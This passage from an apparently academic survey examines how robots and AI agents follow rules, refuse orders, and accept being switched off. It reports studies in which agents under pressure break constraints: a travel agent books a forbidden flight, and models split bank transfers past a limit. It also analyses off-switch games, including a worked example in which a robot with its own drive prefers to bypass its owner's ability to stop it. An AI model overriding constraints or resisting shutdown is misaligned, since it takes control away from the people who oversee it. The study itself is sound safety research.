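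In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to another model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and had it resume work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

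A model can outperform all its competitors and still break rules too often for a home with children. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. The company also doesn't expect written rules to be enough. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems prevent collisions.

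### When a rule blocks the goal

A barrier function that keeps the robot half a metre from a child makes the same calculation whatever the robot's goal is. A language model, by contrast, usually reads the goal and the rule together, and it both plans how to reach the goal and checks whether the rule allows the plan. If the rule blocks the goal, the model can reinterpret the rule so that it allows the goal.

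Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, describe this with a simple model. Let *F*(*a*) be the agent's estimate of the chance that action *a* will fail to reach the goal, and let *V*(*a*) be 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The agent picks the action with the lowest value of

*P* · *F*(*a*) + λ*V*(*a*),

where λ is a fixed penalty for breaking a rule and *P* is the pressure. Pressure rises as more work remains, as time or other resources run out, and as the user insists on urgency. Suppose λ is 5, keeping the rule means certain failure, and breaking it means certain success. At a pressure of 3, the agent keeps the rule, because failure costs 3 and a violation costs 5. At a pressure of 6, it breaks the rule. A rule that its author meant as a hard constraint has become a soft one. Jiang and colleagues offer the formula as a way of thinking about agents, not as something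 to calculate.

Their experiments, published in September 2026, tested software agents on tasks such as planning trips and using websites. The researchers added strict rules and designed tasks whose only workable or efficient solution broke one, so the right response was often to explain why the task couldn't be done. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight as an exception.

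Under high pressure, the average share of constraints that GPT-4o satisfied fell from 0.711 to 0.545, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.692 to 0.468. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations didn't help, since its share still fell from 0.709 to 0.529. GPT-4o's ratings of the agents' reasoning suggested that the review made the agent slightly more inclined to justify breaking rules. Hiding signals of urgency from the planning part of the system reduced Gemini's drop from 0.224 to 0.125 but made little difference for GPT-4o.

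Jiang and colleagues conclude that capable agents break rules to succeed. GPT-4o's success score rose from 0.609 to 0.690 under pressure, but that score also counts justified refusals, so the increase may not have come from breaking rules. Gemini's success score fell along with its rule-keeping, so it seems more likely that the model was struggling with a hard task than that it was breaking rules to succeed. The evidence that rule-keeping gets worse under pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

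In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested whether models follow a rule as well when they can act as when they can only talk. They told two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to handle simulated bank transfers of up to $1,000 each and not to split payments to get round the limit. Across 1,500 trials, the models received the same requests with and without a tool for making transfers. The table shows how often they broke or tried to break the rules when they had the tool.

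| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as an "internal correction" | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never recommended a violation, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases for any type of request. A model can evidently explain a rule correctly and then break it, so benchmarks that only ask questions should be treated with caution. Emergencies produced the fewest violations of the four special types of request, and Llama with the tool broke the rules in most ordinary requests, so the study gives little support to the idea that high stakes make models less likely to follow rules. Ambiguity and arithmetic led to more violations than emergencies did, so confusion may explain much of the result.

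Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which the software blocked forbidden transfers. Llama still attempted them in 82% of the cases that required arithmetic. A safety filter on a robot could similarly prevent accidents while hiding how often the model issued dangerous commands, unless someone logged the blocked commands.

None of these agents had a body, and all the models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages can't be applied to robots. *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that text-based tests are a limited guide to machines whose every action can change the danger around them. The underlying weakness probably carries over, though, because Gemini Robotics ER 2 also receives instructions in words and acts by calling tools, which in its case move arms and legs.

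A robot that chooses its own goals may face less of this pressure than one with an assigned task. If a rule keeps the kitchen robot away from the wine glasses, the robot can practise with mugs instead, and AutoRT lost almost nothing when it rejected a task. A robot sent to fetch medicine can't choose a different goal. But a self-directed robot's drive for novelty can create its own pressure, as AutoRT's weak screening of "creative" tasks suggests.

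### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

Sometimes a robot can't satisfy all its rules. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) classifies the ways this can happen. The kitchen examples are not from the paper.

| Source of the conflict | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| The rules contradict each other | One rule is to keep the door shut, another to leave it open for the cat |
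| The rules protect values with no common measure | Watching a sick guest protects her health but invades her privacy |
| There isn't enough time or space | Two pans boil over at once |
| Obeying one rule makes another impossible to obey | Mopping up a spill leaves the floor too wet to keep the walkway safe |
| The robot doesn't know enough | It can't tell whether the bag on the chair is the guest's |

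Designers can find many direct contradictions by examining the rules before the robot starts work. Other conflicts often depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. Jones and colleagues studied these conflicts with simulations of an uncrewed ship.

In one scenario, a ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back ten nautical miles, but the sailor may be up to fifteen miles back. A policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of reaching port worked well on average over 1,000 runs, but in some of them the ship saw the sailor and then turned for home. Most people would find that much worse than abandoning a search that had found nobody. A policy of never leaving a sailor once spotted performed almost as well on both measures. The ship therefore needs a rule whose force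 depends on what it has found so far, which a single fixed weight can't provide.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the uncrewed ship can reach only one. Ranking the rules doesn't help, because all four attacks fall under the same duty. Winfield's robot had the same problem when two other robots headed for the hole. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest attack, going to the ship with the highest likely ransom, and combining the ransom with the chance of arriving in time. The combination prevented the largest losses on average, but its advantage depended on current information. When some merchant ships had new water cannons and the uncrewed ship ignored a memo about them, it protected vessels that could have defended themselves.

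The best answer may be an action that removes the conflict. In a third case, the ship has to choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unknown object that may drift away. It sends a small flying drone to mark the object with a beacon, goes after the pirates and inspects the object later. To come up with this plan, the ship has to recognise that the problem is a lack of time and that a drone meant for tracking lifeboats could also track the object.

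Jones and colleagues didn't ask people what they would want the ship to do, and their simulations assume that the relevant knowledge is available. They list seven kinds of knowledge that such an agent needs, including how reliable its information is and which type of conflict it faces, and found no existing method that covers all seven. They think goal reasoning is a promising place to start, since goal reasoning systems already revise their goals when events don't match the plan.

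Language models know a lot about what people expect, which is a good reason to let them interpret rules. But a model that can make a sensible exception for a drowning sailor can also make a poor one for a traveller who is late for Tokyo. An owner can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which rules have no exceptions and enforcing those with a formal filter. For the other rules, she can tell the robot to ask her when it is unsure, an instruction included in one of the generated constitutions from Sermanet and colleagues. The robot would have time to ask before doing anything about the neighbours' dog, but not if a child were about to fall off a stool.

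## When a robot may refuse an order and why it might accept being stopped

A robot that asks its owner what to do may get a bad answer. She might tell the kitchen robot to carry a pan of boiling water across the room when a toddler she hasn't noticed is playing on the floor. Most people would want the robot to refuse, but they would not want it to enter the bedroom against her rules or keep moving after she pressed its stop button.

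A robot can disobey people in three ways. It can refuse a goal by not doing something a person has asked for, break a constraint by doing something people have ruled out, or resist a stop command by carrying on regardless or making sure that nobody can give the command. A robot can refuse goals without breaking a constraint or resisting a stop. For example, it can decline to carry a pan but still keep out of a bedroom that is off limits and halt whenever somebody presses its stop button. Refusal is sometimes the only way to keep to a constraint, as when a visitor tells the robot to open another guest's bag and its constraints forbid this. Resisting a stop command is the most serious of the three, because people rely on being able to stop a robot when it gets anything else wrong.

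*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) puts refusals and broken constraints on a single scale that rises with the machine's autonomy. Low on the scale, a robot vacuum refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its way. Higher up, a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire, and at the top a machine rejects its whole mission. Mirsky finds that the upper levels are uncommon in current systems. Designers can permit refusals and still forbid a robot to break through fences, even though both behaviors are on the same scale.

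### Guide dogs and robots that say no

"Hop up" is the command that gets a stalled guide dog moving again. Trainers teach the dogs to ignore it when obeying would be dangerous, such as when a car is coming. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, call this intelligent disobedience and challenge researchers to build a robot that does the job at least as well. Only about 2% of blind people work with a guide dog, and each dog costs over $50,000 to raise and train. The robot would have to do the following:

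1. Understand its standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. Work out what she wants now, such as getting to the pharmacy.
3. Work out how she plans to get there, including which crossing she means to use.
4. Check whether her plan conflicts with the standing objectives.
5. If it does, choose a response, such as waiting for the car to pass or leading her to another crossing.

A wheelchair that brakes before it hits a wall isn't intelligently disobedient, because it doesn't reason about where its user is trying to go. The same is true of most safety filters. Mirsky adds that an intelligently disobedient robot would look beyond the immediate order. If the next turn were safe but led to a crossing that the handler couldn't manage, the robot would suggest another route before they got there.

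The guide robot is a proposal, but Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, demonstrated a simpler kind of refusal on Nao, a small humanoid robot. They list five conditions an order must meet before a robot should accept it. The kitchen examples are not from the paper.

| Condition | When the kitchen robot should refuse |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has never learned how to descale a kettle |
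| Capacity | Its arm can't reach the top shelf |
| Priority and timing | It is mopping up a spill that somebody could slip on |
| Social role | A visitor tries to change the owner's settings |
| Permissibility | Carrying out the order could hurt somebody |

The last two conditions combine in one rule. If φ is the result that a person wants, then

obl(φ) ∧ ¬per(¬φ) ⇒ goal(φ).

The robot adopts an outcome as a goal if it has an obligation to bring that outcome about and no permission to refuse. It has permission to refuse anything that might harm someone, including itself.

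In the demonstration, a person told the Nao, which was standing at an edge, to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave the reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot agreed, and at the next order it walked. The promise worked because the safety rule allowed for exceptions. Someone who didn't intend to catch the robot could apparently have made the same promise, so a robot that protects people would need a better reason to withdraw a refusal.

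### Refusing for the robot's own reasons

In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) use the term "rebel agents" for AI agents that can object to or reject the goals and plans others assign to them, or challenge how others behave. They introduce the idea with an imaginary engineer who won't continue with a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw. They think AI agents could have equally good reasons to refuse, such as safety, ethics and loyalty to a team.

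Their list also includes self-actualisation. An agent that never stops learning might object to a task because it would learn nothing from doing it. The kitchen robot has little left to learn about opening the cupboard, so it could refuse to put the mugs away, which few owners would tolerate.

In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) exclude such cases from intelligent disobedience, which covers only refusals for the handler's sake. A rebel agent may also have motives unrelated or opposed to the handler's. Unrelated motives aren't always bad, and Mirsky and Stone suggest that people might want an assistive robot to collect research data while it works. But any goal that a robot sets for itself could give it a reason to reject a goal that someone else gives it.

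*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, by Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, describes a hypothetical delivery drone with a strong drive to preserve life. The drone sees a car crash, forms the goal of helping, and flies the driver to hospital, which leaves it too little fuel to deliver its parcel. Hardly anyone would object, but a robot that abandoned an errand to the chemist because it had found an interesting stack of glasses would be using the same mechanism. Whether such a refusal is acceptable depends on which drives the designers allow to outrank an order. Dannenhauer and colleagues also want any agent that can rebel to explain itself, because its operator will find it harder to predict. The drone's operator might see only that it had turned away from its destination.

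### Directives that outrank the task

*R-HTN* gives an agent a set of built-in directives that take precedence over its user's orders. A directive is a test that comes out true when something is wrong, such as when the agent is in a forbidden zone. The agent uses a hierarchical task network, a planning method that breaks a task into smaller ones until it reaches single actions. It works as follows:

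1. The agent breaks down its task until it has an action to perform next.
2. It tests its current situation against every directive.
3. If nothing is wrong, it predicts the result of the action and tests that too.
4. If the prediction also passes, it performs the action, observes what happened and continues.
5. If either test finds a problem, a nonadaptive agent stops and waits for a new command. An adaptive agent changes its plan, for example by moving to whichever permitted square is closest to its destination.

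The researchers tested this with five simulated drones on a grid of 400 squares. A simulated user gave each drone a destination, and ten red zones, representing something like bad weather, moved around at random. Drones that simply obeyed entered red zones or moved within them four to six times per run, and on average only two or three of the five reached their destinations. Entering a zone used a lot of energy, so many ran out on the way. The adaptive drones never entered a zone, and four or more usually arrived. The nonadaptive drones also stayed out, but only about two arrived, because they gave up whenever a zone was in the way.

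The perfect record was partly due to the test's design. Red zones never appeared on top of a drone and always had a gap between them, and every action had a predictable result, so looking one step ahead was enough. The method also has no good way to handle conflicting directives. If a drone could avoid a crash only by flying through a red zone, it would choose between the directives arbitrarily.

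Refusing one goal can also protect a robot's other goals. In *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures*, Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux (2020) simulated a gardening robot ordered to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its herbicide also killed plants on neighbouring squares. Once it had killed a native plant this way, it refused to spray where the same thing would happen again. Across 2,000 random gardens, it achieved a larger share of its goals than a robot that never refused.

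Mohammad and colleagues describe an earlier design by Boggs and colleagues in which the agent asks a person for permission to rebel. If the person refuses, the agent decides partly by chance whether to comply. That may be useful for studying rebellion in a simulation, but an owner who refuses permission would want to know what the robot will do.

### Who has the last word

The main worry about refusal is that it gives a person's decision to a machine, which may have worse judgment. One model's refusal to let a user cut a banana was harmless, but a robot that withheld medicine because it mistook the dose could do serious harm. Mirsky and Stone accept that a care robot should support its user's autonomy and that refusing the user's orders may conflict with this. Mirsky also warns that people could make a machine override its own safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey.

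Designers can reduce these risks by allowing a robot that refuses an order only to stop and explain why. The robot then can't substitute its own plan, and the owner can correct its mistake or do the job herself. But robots limited this way may complete fewer tasks. The nonadaptive drones behaved as this limit would require, and about half as many arrived as with the adaptive version. For many household tasks, though, a robot that stops too often is only a nuisance.

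*R-HTN* also recommends letting users override a refusal. That would suit a robot that wrongly protects a banana, but not a guide robot. The handler who repeats "hop up" can't see the car, so an override would remove the protection just when she needed it. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to make the final decision in certain dangerous situations, which makes its designers accountable for what it decides. Even stopping can involve some force, because the robot may have to hold the handler back. A sensible compromise would let people override refusals that protect only the robot or their own property, and would restrict overrides much more tightly when somebody could get badly hurt.

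None of this supports a robot that ignores a stop command. A guide robot ends up standing still whether it refuses to cross or stops when told. Sometimes it shouldn't stop immediately. If told to stop halfway across the road, for example, it should get its handler to the kerb first. That allows it a few seconds' delay to stop safely, but doesn't give it a right to carry on.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

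A robot may have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, as with Omohundro's chess robot. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would instead want a person to be able to switch it off. Their robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once without asking her, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

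Suppose the kitchen robot is considering rearranging the cupboard. To use made-up numbers, there is a 0.8 chance that the owner would like the result, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 0.2 chance that it would ruin an arrangement she needs, which would be worth −20. She knows which outcome would happen, but the robot doesn't.

| The robot's choice | If she would like it | If she wouldn't | Average value |
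|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Tell her and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because she stops the robot only when the plan is bad. In general, if *U* is the value of the plan to her, waiting for a person who never errs has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least max(E[*U*], 0), the most the robot can expect if it decides alone, and strictly more whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn something about what she wants from her decision, whereas it would learn nothing about this from a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning.

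People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Stopping good plans then costs 8*e* on average, and allowing bad ones costs 4*e*, so waiting is worth

8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4, the value of acting at once, as long as *e* is below one third. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that she would like the new arrangement. At 99% confidence, it would wait only if she erred less than about 2% of the time.

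Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the child, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has no idea when to press the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

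Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no idea which plans to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more options, and a robot that invents its own tasks has a great many. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had other sources, as a robot built to keep learning would have in plenty, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

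### When obedience is worth the cost

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended the question from the off switch to orders in general. In their model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. The robot learns what she values only from her orders. Its autonomy advantage is

E[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*o*)],

where *R*(*o*) is the value to her of the action she ordered and *R*(*a*) is the value of the one the robot takes. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than her own decisions.

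Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences will do better by sometimes disobeying. The more it learns, the closer it comes to following only the orders it would have chosen anyway. They think a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

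The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate idea of what its owner might care about. Suppose a kitchen robot can bring no mugs, one mug or two, and its designers have assumed that every extra mug adds or subtracts the same value. Under that assumption, the best number is always two or none. If the owner is alone and asks for one mug, the robot can't represent a preference for exactly one, so it treats her order as a mistake however often she repeats it. Milli and colleagues prove that robots of this type never follow an order that no preference they can represent would make best.

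In their simulations, robots that were unaware of some things people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary at first but still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, its model of what people cared about was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when its model was incomplete and equally well when its model was complete.

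Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their reasoning applies especially to a household robot, because no designer can list everything a family cares about. It also suggests that a robot should never weigh whether to obey a stop command, because a robot that treated "stop" like any other order could come to ignore it whenever it was confident that the owner was wrong.

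### Adding a drive of the robot's own

In both models, the robot wants only what is good for the person. A robot that sets its own goals usually has another source of reward, such as novelty or learning progress. To see what difference this makes, suppose that the kitchen robot also gains *b* whenever it gets to rearrange the cupboard, whether or not the owner likes the result. Acting at once is now worth 4 + *b*. If she never errs, she lets the robot go ahead 80% of the time, so waiting is worth 8 + 0.8*b*. The robot waits only if

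8 + 0.8*b* > 4 + *b*,

which means that *b* has to be below 20. Above that, the robot's gain from a bad plan is greater than the owner's loss, so it would rather not give her the chance to stop it. If she sometimes errs, a much weaker drive is enough.

| How often the owner errs | Value of waiting without the drive | Drive above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 | 20 |
| 10% of the time | 6.8 | 10.8 |
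| 20% of the time | 5.6 | 5 |
| 30% of the time | 4.4 | 1.1 |

This is an illustration, not a result from either paper, and the numbers would differ in another case. But it shows that a robot can care about its owner, be unsure what she wants, and still have a reason to bypass her. The drive doesn't have to be hostile or related to survival.

A designer could try to cancel the drive by also awarding *b* whenever the owner stops the robot. Waiting would then be worth 8 + *b*, which is always more than 4 + *b*. But the robot would earn *b* for proposing any plan, including one it knew she would reject. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work by Soares and colleagues (2015) that also adjusted a robot's utility function to make it accept shutdown. At best, this left the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

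Today's self-directed robots don't make calculations about their off switches, but learning could still lead them to avoid interruption. If an interrupted attempt counts as a failure, a robot guided by learning progress might end up practising mostly where nobody interrupts it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) on preventing this kind of distortion. With some limits on how often people interrupt, certain learning methods arrive at the same behaviour as they would without interruptions.

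If stop commands have strict priority over every drive, no value of *b* can outweigh them. Microsoft takes a similar approach in a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is a statement of intent and not evidence that a model will comply. A robot can also have a button that cuts power to its motors, which works whatever the model has learned, as long as somebody can reach it.

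## Who is morally responsible when a robot chose the goal

Suppose the kitchen robot drops a wine glass before anyone can reach the stop button, and a visiting child steps on a splinter and cuts her foot badly. If the robot had chosen to practise stacking glasses and nobody had asked it to, some philosophers think there may be nobody the child's parents can fairly blame.

### The conditions for blame

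A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. Philosophers usually blame her only if she meets a control condition and a knowledge condition. The control condition requires that she was free to decide what to do and had a suitable alternative. The knowledge condition requires that she knew the relevant facts or could reasonably have known them. A host who serves peanuts isn't to blame for a guest's allergic reaction if the guest never mentioned the allergy, but she is if he warned her and she forgot.

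*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how people apply these conditions to ordinary machines. The manual explains what the machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

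### The gap argument

Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons and adds a discussion of whether the machine itself could be responsible. Together they give the following argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
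2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so nobody can predict or control everything it does.
3. For some of the harm it causes, its makers, owners and users therefore all fail to meet the conditions.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either.
5. Blame still seems called for.

A harm like this creates a responsibility gap, which Da Silva (2024) describes in *Responsibility Gaps* as a mismatch between how much responsibility people bear under leading theories and how much they bear according to strong intuitions.

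Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programmers gradually lose control. A traditional programmer writes every line and can find a faulty one, whereas the designer of a neural network can test it but can't read what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, the system also keeps learning by trial and error while people use it, so the designer has to permit mistakes. If the machine moves around on its own, she may not hear about a mistake until much later.

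In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks the programmers may have a good excuse, because they warned the buyers about the risk and the aircraft has since learned from its own experience. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. If the aircraft were merely unreliable, Sparrow would hold the officer who sent it responsible, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target. He does not think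 this comparison holds for a weapon that really chooses its own targets.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and law have to adapt. But Sparrow thinks armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

### One injury with three histories

The third premise depends on how much control and knowledge a person needs to be morally responsible. Suppose the same glass breaks in the same place and cuts the same child in several cases that differ only in why the robot was handling it.

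| History | Who chose the goal | Who chose the method | What the owner could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered task: she told the robot to carry the glasses to the table | The owner | The robot, as the manual describes | It would carry glass past the child |
| Learned shortcut: she told it to clear the table, and it had learned to push four glasses along at once | The owner | The robot, in a way nobody foresaw | It would move glass near the child, but not how |
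| Self-set goal: nobody gave it a task, and it was practising stacking | The robot, using a score its designers wrote | The robot | It might be doing almost anything within its reach |

If the owner ordered the task, she is the obvious person to blame. She decided when the robot would carry the glasses and could have looked for the child first. If the gripper was faulty, the manufacturer bears some or all of the blame.

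As with the galloping dog, the learned shortcut weakens her control, because she didn't choose the risky method, and it also weakens her knowledge. But she still knew the robot would be moving glass near a barefoot child, which was reason enough to send the child out of the kitchen.

When the robot sets the goal, the owner gives no order, so she misses the chance to check for danger when giving one. It's also harder for her to take precautions, since the robot could just as easily have been opening drawers or trying to lift the kettle.

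Matthias's argument depends on learned behaviour that nobody could predict, which the shortcut already involves, so it doesn't require a self-set goal. Self-set goals widen the responsibility gap because people know less about what the robot will do and have fewer chances to intervene. They also remove a possible excuse. A robot that clears the table carelessly is at least doing something its owner wanted, whereas stacking glasses is useful only as practice, which the robot could have done with plastic cups. That makes it harder to justify exposing a child to the risk.

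Self-set goals matter more in Sparrow's argument. He holds that if an agent acts on ends it has chosen through its own reasoning, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. A fully autonomous robot might fit this description, but the kitchen robot doesn't, because its designers wrote the score that led it to stack glasses.

### Whether the robot could be to blame

Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. He considers docking a robot's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. None of these would be a punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people took seriously. They would also have to feel that they had wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. Taking ten points from the kitchen robot's reward might make it avoid glasses, but people would not have wronged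 it if they later learned that the cat had knocked the glass over.

A robot that could suffer like this would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a human's place would still put a person at risk. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever reach that point.

Even if blame doesn't require suffering, today's robots don't meet several other conditions for responsibility that Hakli and Mäkelä mention. Dennett requires higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about one's own desires. Raffaele Rodogno requires feelings and an understanding of when they are appropriate, and Christian Neuhäuser points to the ability to consider actions from a moral point of view. The kitchen robot has none of these. By Hakli and Mäkelä's own argument from history, even a robot that had them all would not be responsible, because engineers gave it its motives.

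People could still impose sanctions on a machine without thinking it deserved them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. They suggest similar treatment for some AI agents, especially those whose owners have died or can't be found. Victims could then bring a claim against the agent, though they still wouldn't have anyone to blame.

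If the robot isn't responsible, it is harder to excuse the people behind it. Sparrow's comparison with parents works for grown children, who are responsible for their own actions. A robot that can't understand what it did is more like a toddler, and a parent who leaves a toddler alone with wine glasses bears some responsibility if they get broken.

Sparrow acknowledges that some agents fall between tools and full moral agents. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they can't fully grasp the moral significance of their actions. He therefore finds it problematic to hold either the children or their commanders responsible for a particular killing. But a commander who sends children into battle is surely to blame for sending them, whatever they do there.

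### The people who released it

Someone who knowingly releases a robot that will set its own goals has also made a choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a military commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians, and that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

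The designers of the kitchen robot didn't need to foresee this particular accident. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot tries to stack glasses 300 times a week, breaks one in every 200 attempts, and has a child in the kitchen for 5% of its practice. On average, it will break 1.5 glasses a week, and one near a child about every 13 weeks. The designers can't tell which attempt will go wrong, but they know enough to make the robot stop handling glass when a child is nearby.

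Matthias argues that statistics can't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that a machine won't make a mistake. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly when it will lead to harm. A driver who speeds past a school every morning is to blame if he hits a child, even though he didn't know on which day a child would run into the road.

Someone who deserves blame for releasing a robot may not deserve blame for the injury it causes. Suppose 1,000 owners leave the same robot running around children, and one child gets hurt. The owner in that house was no more careless than the other 999, and philosophers disagree about whether she deserves more blame. The same puzzle arises with careless drivers, so it isn't unique to robots. If everyone took sensible precautions and the glass broke because of a hidden flaw, nobody would deserve blame, but this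 looks more like an ordinary accident than a gap in responsibility.

The designers of the kitchen robot are probably more responsible than its owner. They chose the score and may have data from many homes, whereas she may know only that the robot learns. She could have locked the glasses away or turned off practice during the visit, but the manufacturer needed to tell her that this was necessary. A babysitter who had never seen the robot would be even less responsible.

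Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance. The holder of a prestigious office would agree to answer for what an unpredictable machine does, even if only this agreement connected her to its actions. A robot company could appoint a director on similar terms, so that the child's parents would know whom to confront.

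However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son hasn't committed his crime. It seems more convincing to say that the agreement gives the director a duty to explain what happened and put things right. It would also give her a strong reason to delay the robot's release until it was safe, if she had the power to.

### Responsibility shared between several people

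Many people may have contributed to the child's injury. One team wrote the learning-progress score, another trained the gripper, a manager approved the release and the owner left the glasses out. Each may have made only a small mistake, or none. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

One response is to hold the company itself responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt this is fair, because a group's members create it for their own purposes and still control what they do on its behalf. They conclude that responsibility ultimately lies with the individual members. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to robots, which can at some point act without continuous human control.

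Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use logic to identify responsible individuals. In their definition, someone is responsible for a bad outcome if she had an action that would have guaranteed preventing it, whatever anyone else did. Their examples involve factories that pollute a river, but the same structure can arise with the robot. Let *m* be 1 if the manufacturer ships a weak gripper and 0 if it doesn't, and let *o* be 1 if the owner later turns off the speed limit and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose that either mistake is enough to injure the child, so the injury happens whenever

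*m* ∨ *o* = 1.

If the manufacturer ships a weak gripper and the owner leaves the speed limit on, the analysis goes as follows:

1. The owner isn't responsible, because nothing she does can now prevent the injury.
2. The manufacturer isn't responsible either. A sound gripper wouldn't have guaranteed the child's safety, because the owner might still have turned off the speed limit.
3. With a sound gripper, however, the owner would have been responsible for any injury. The manufacturer could therefore have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the child got hurt.

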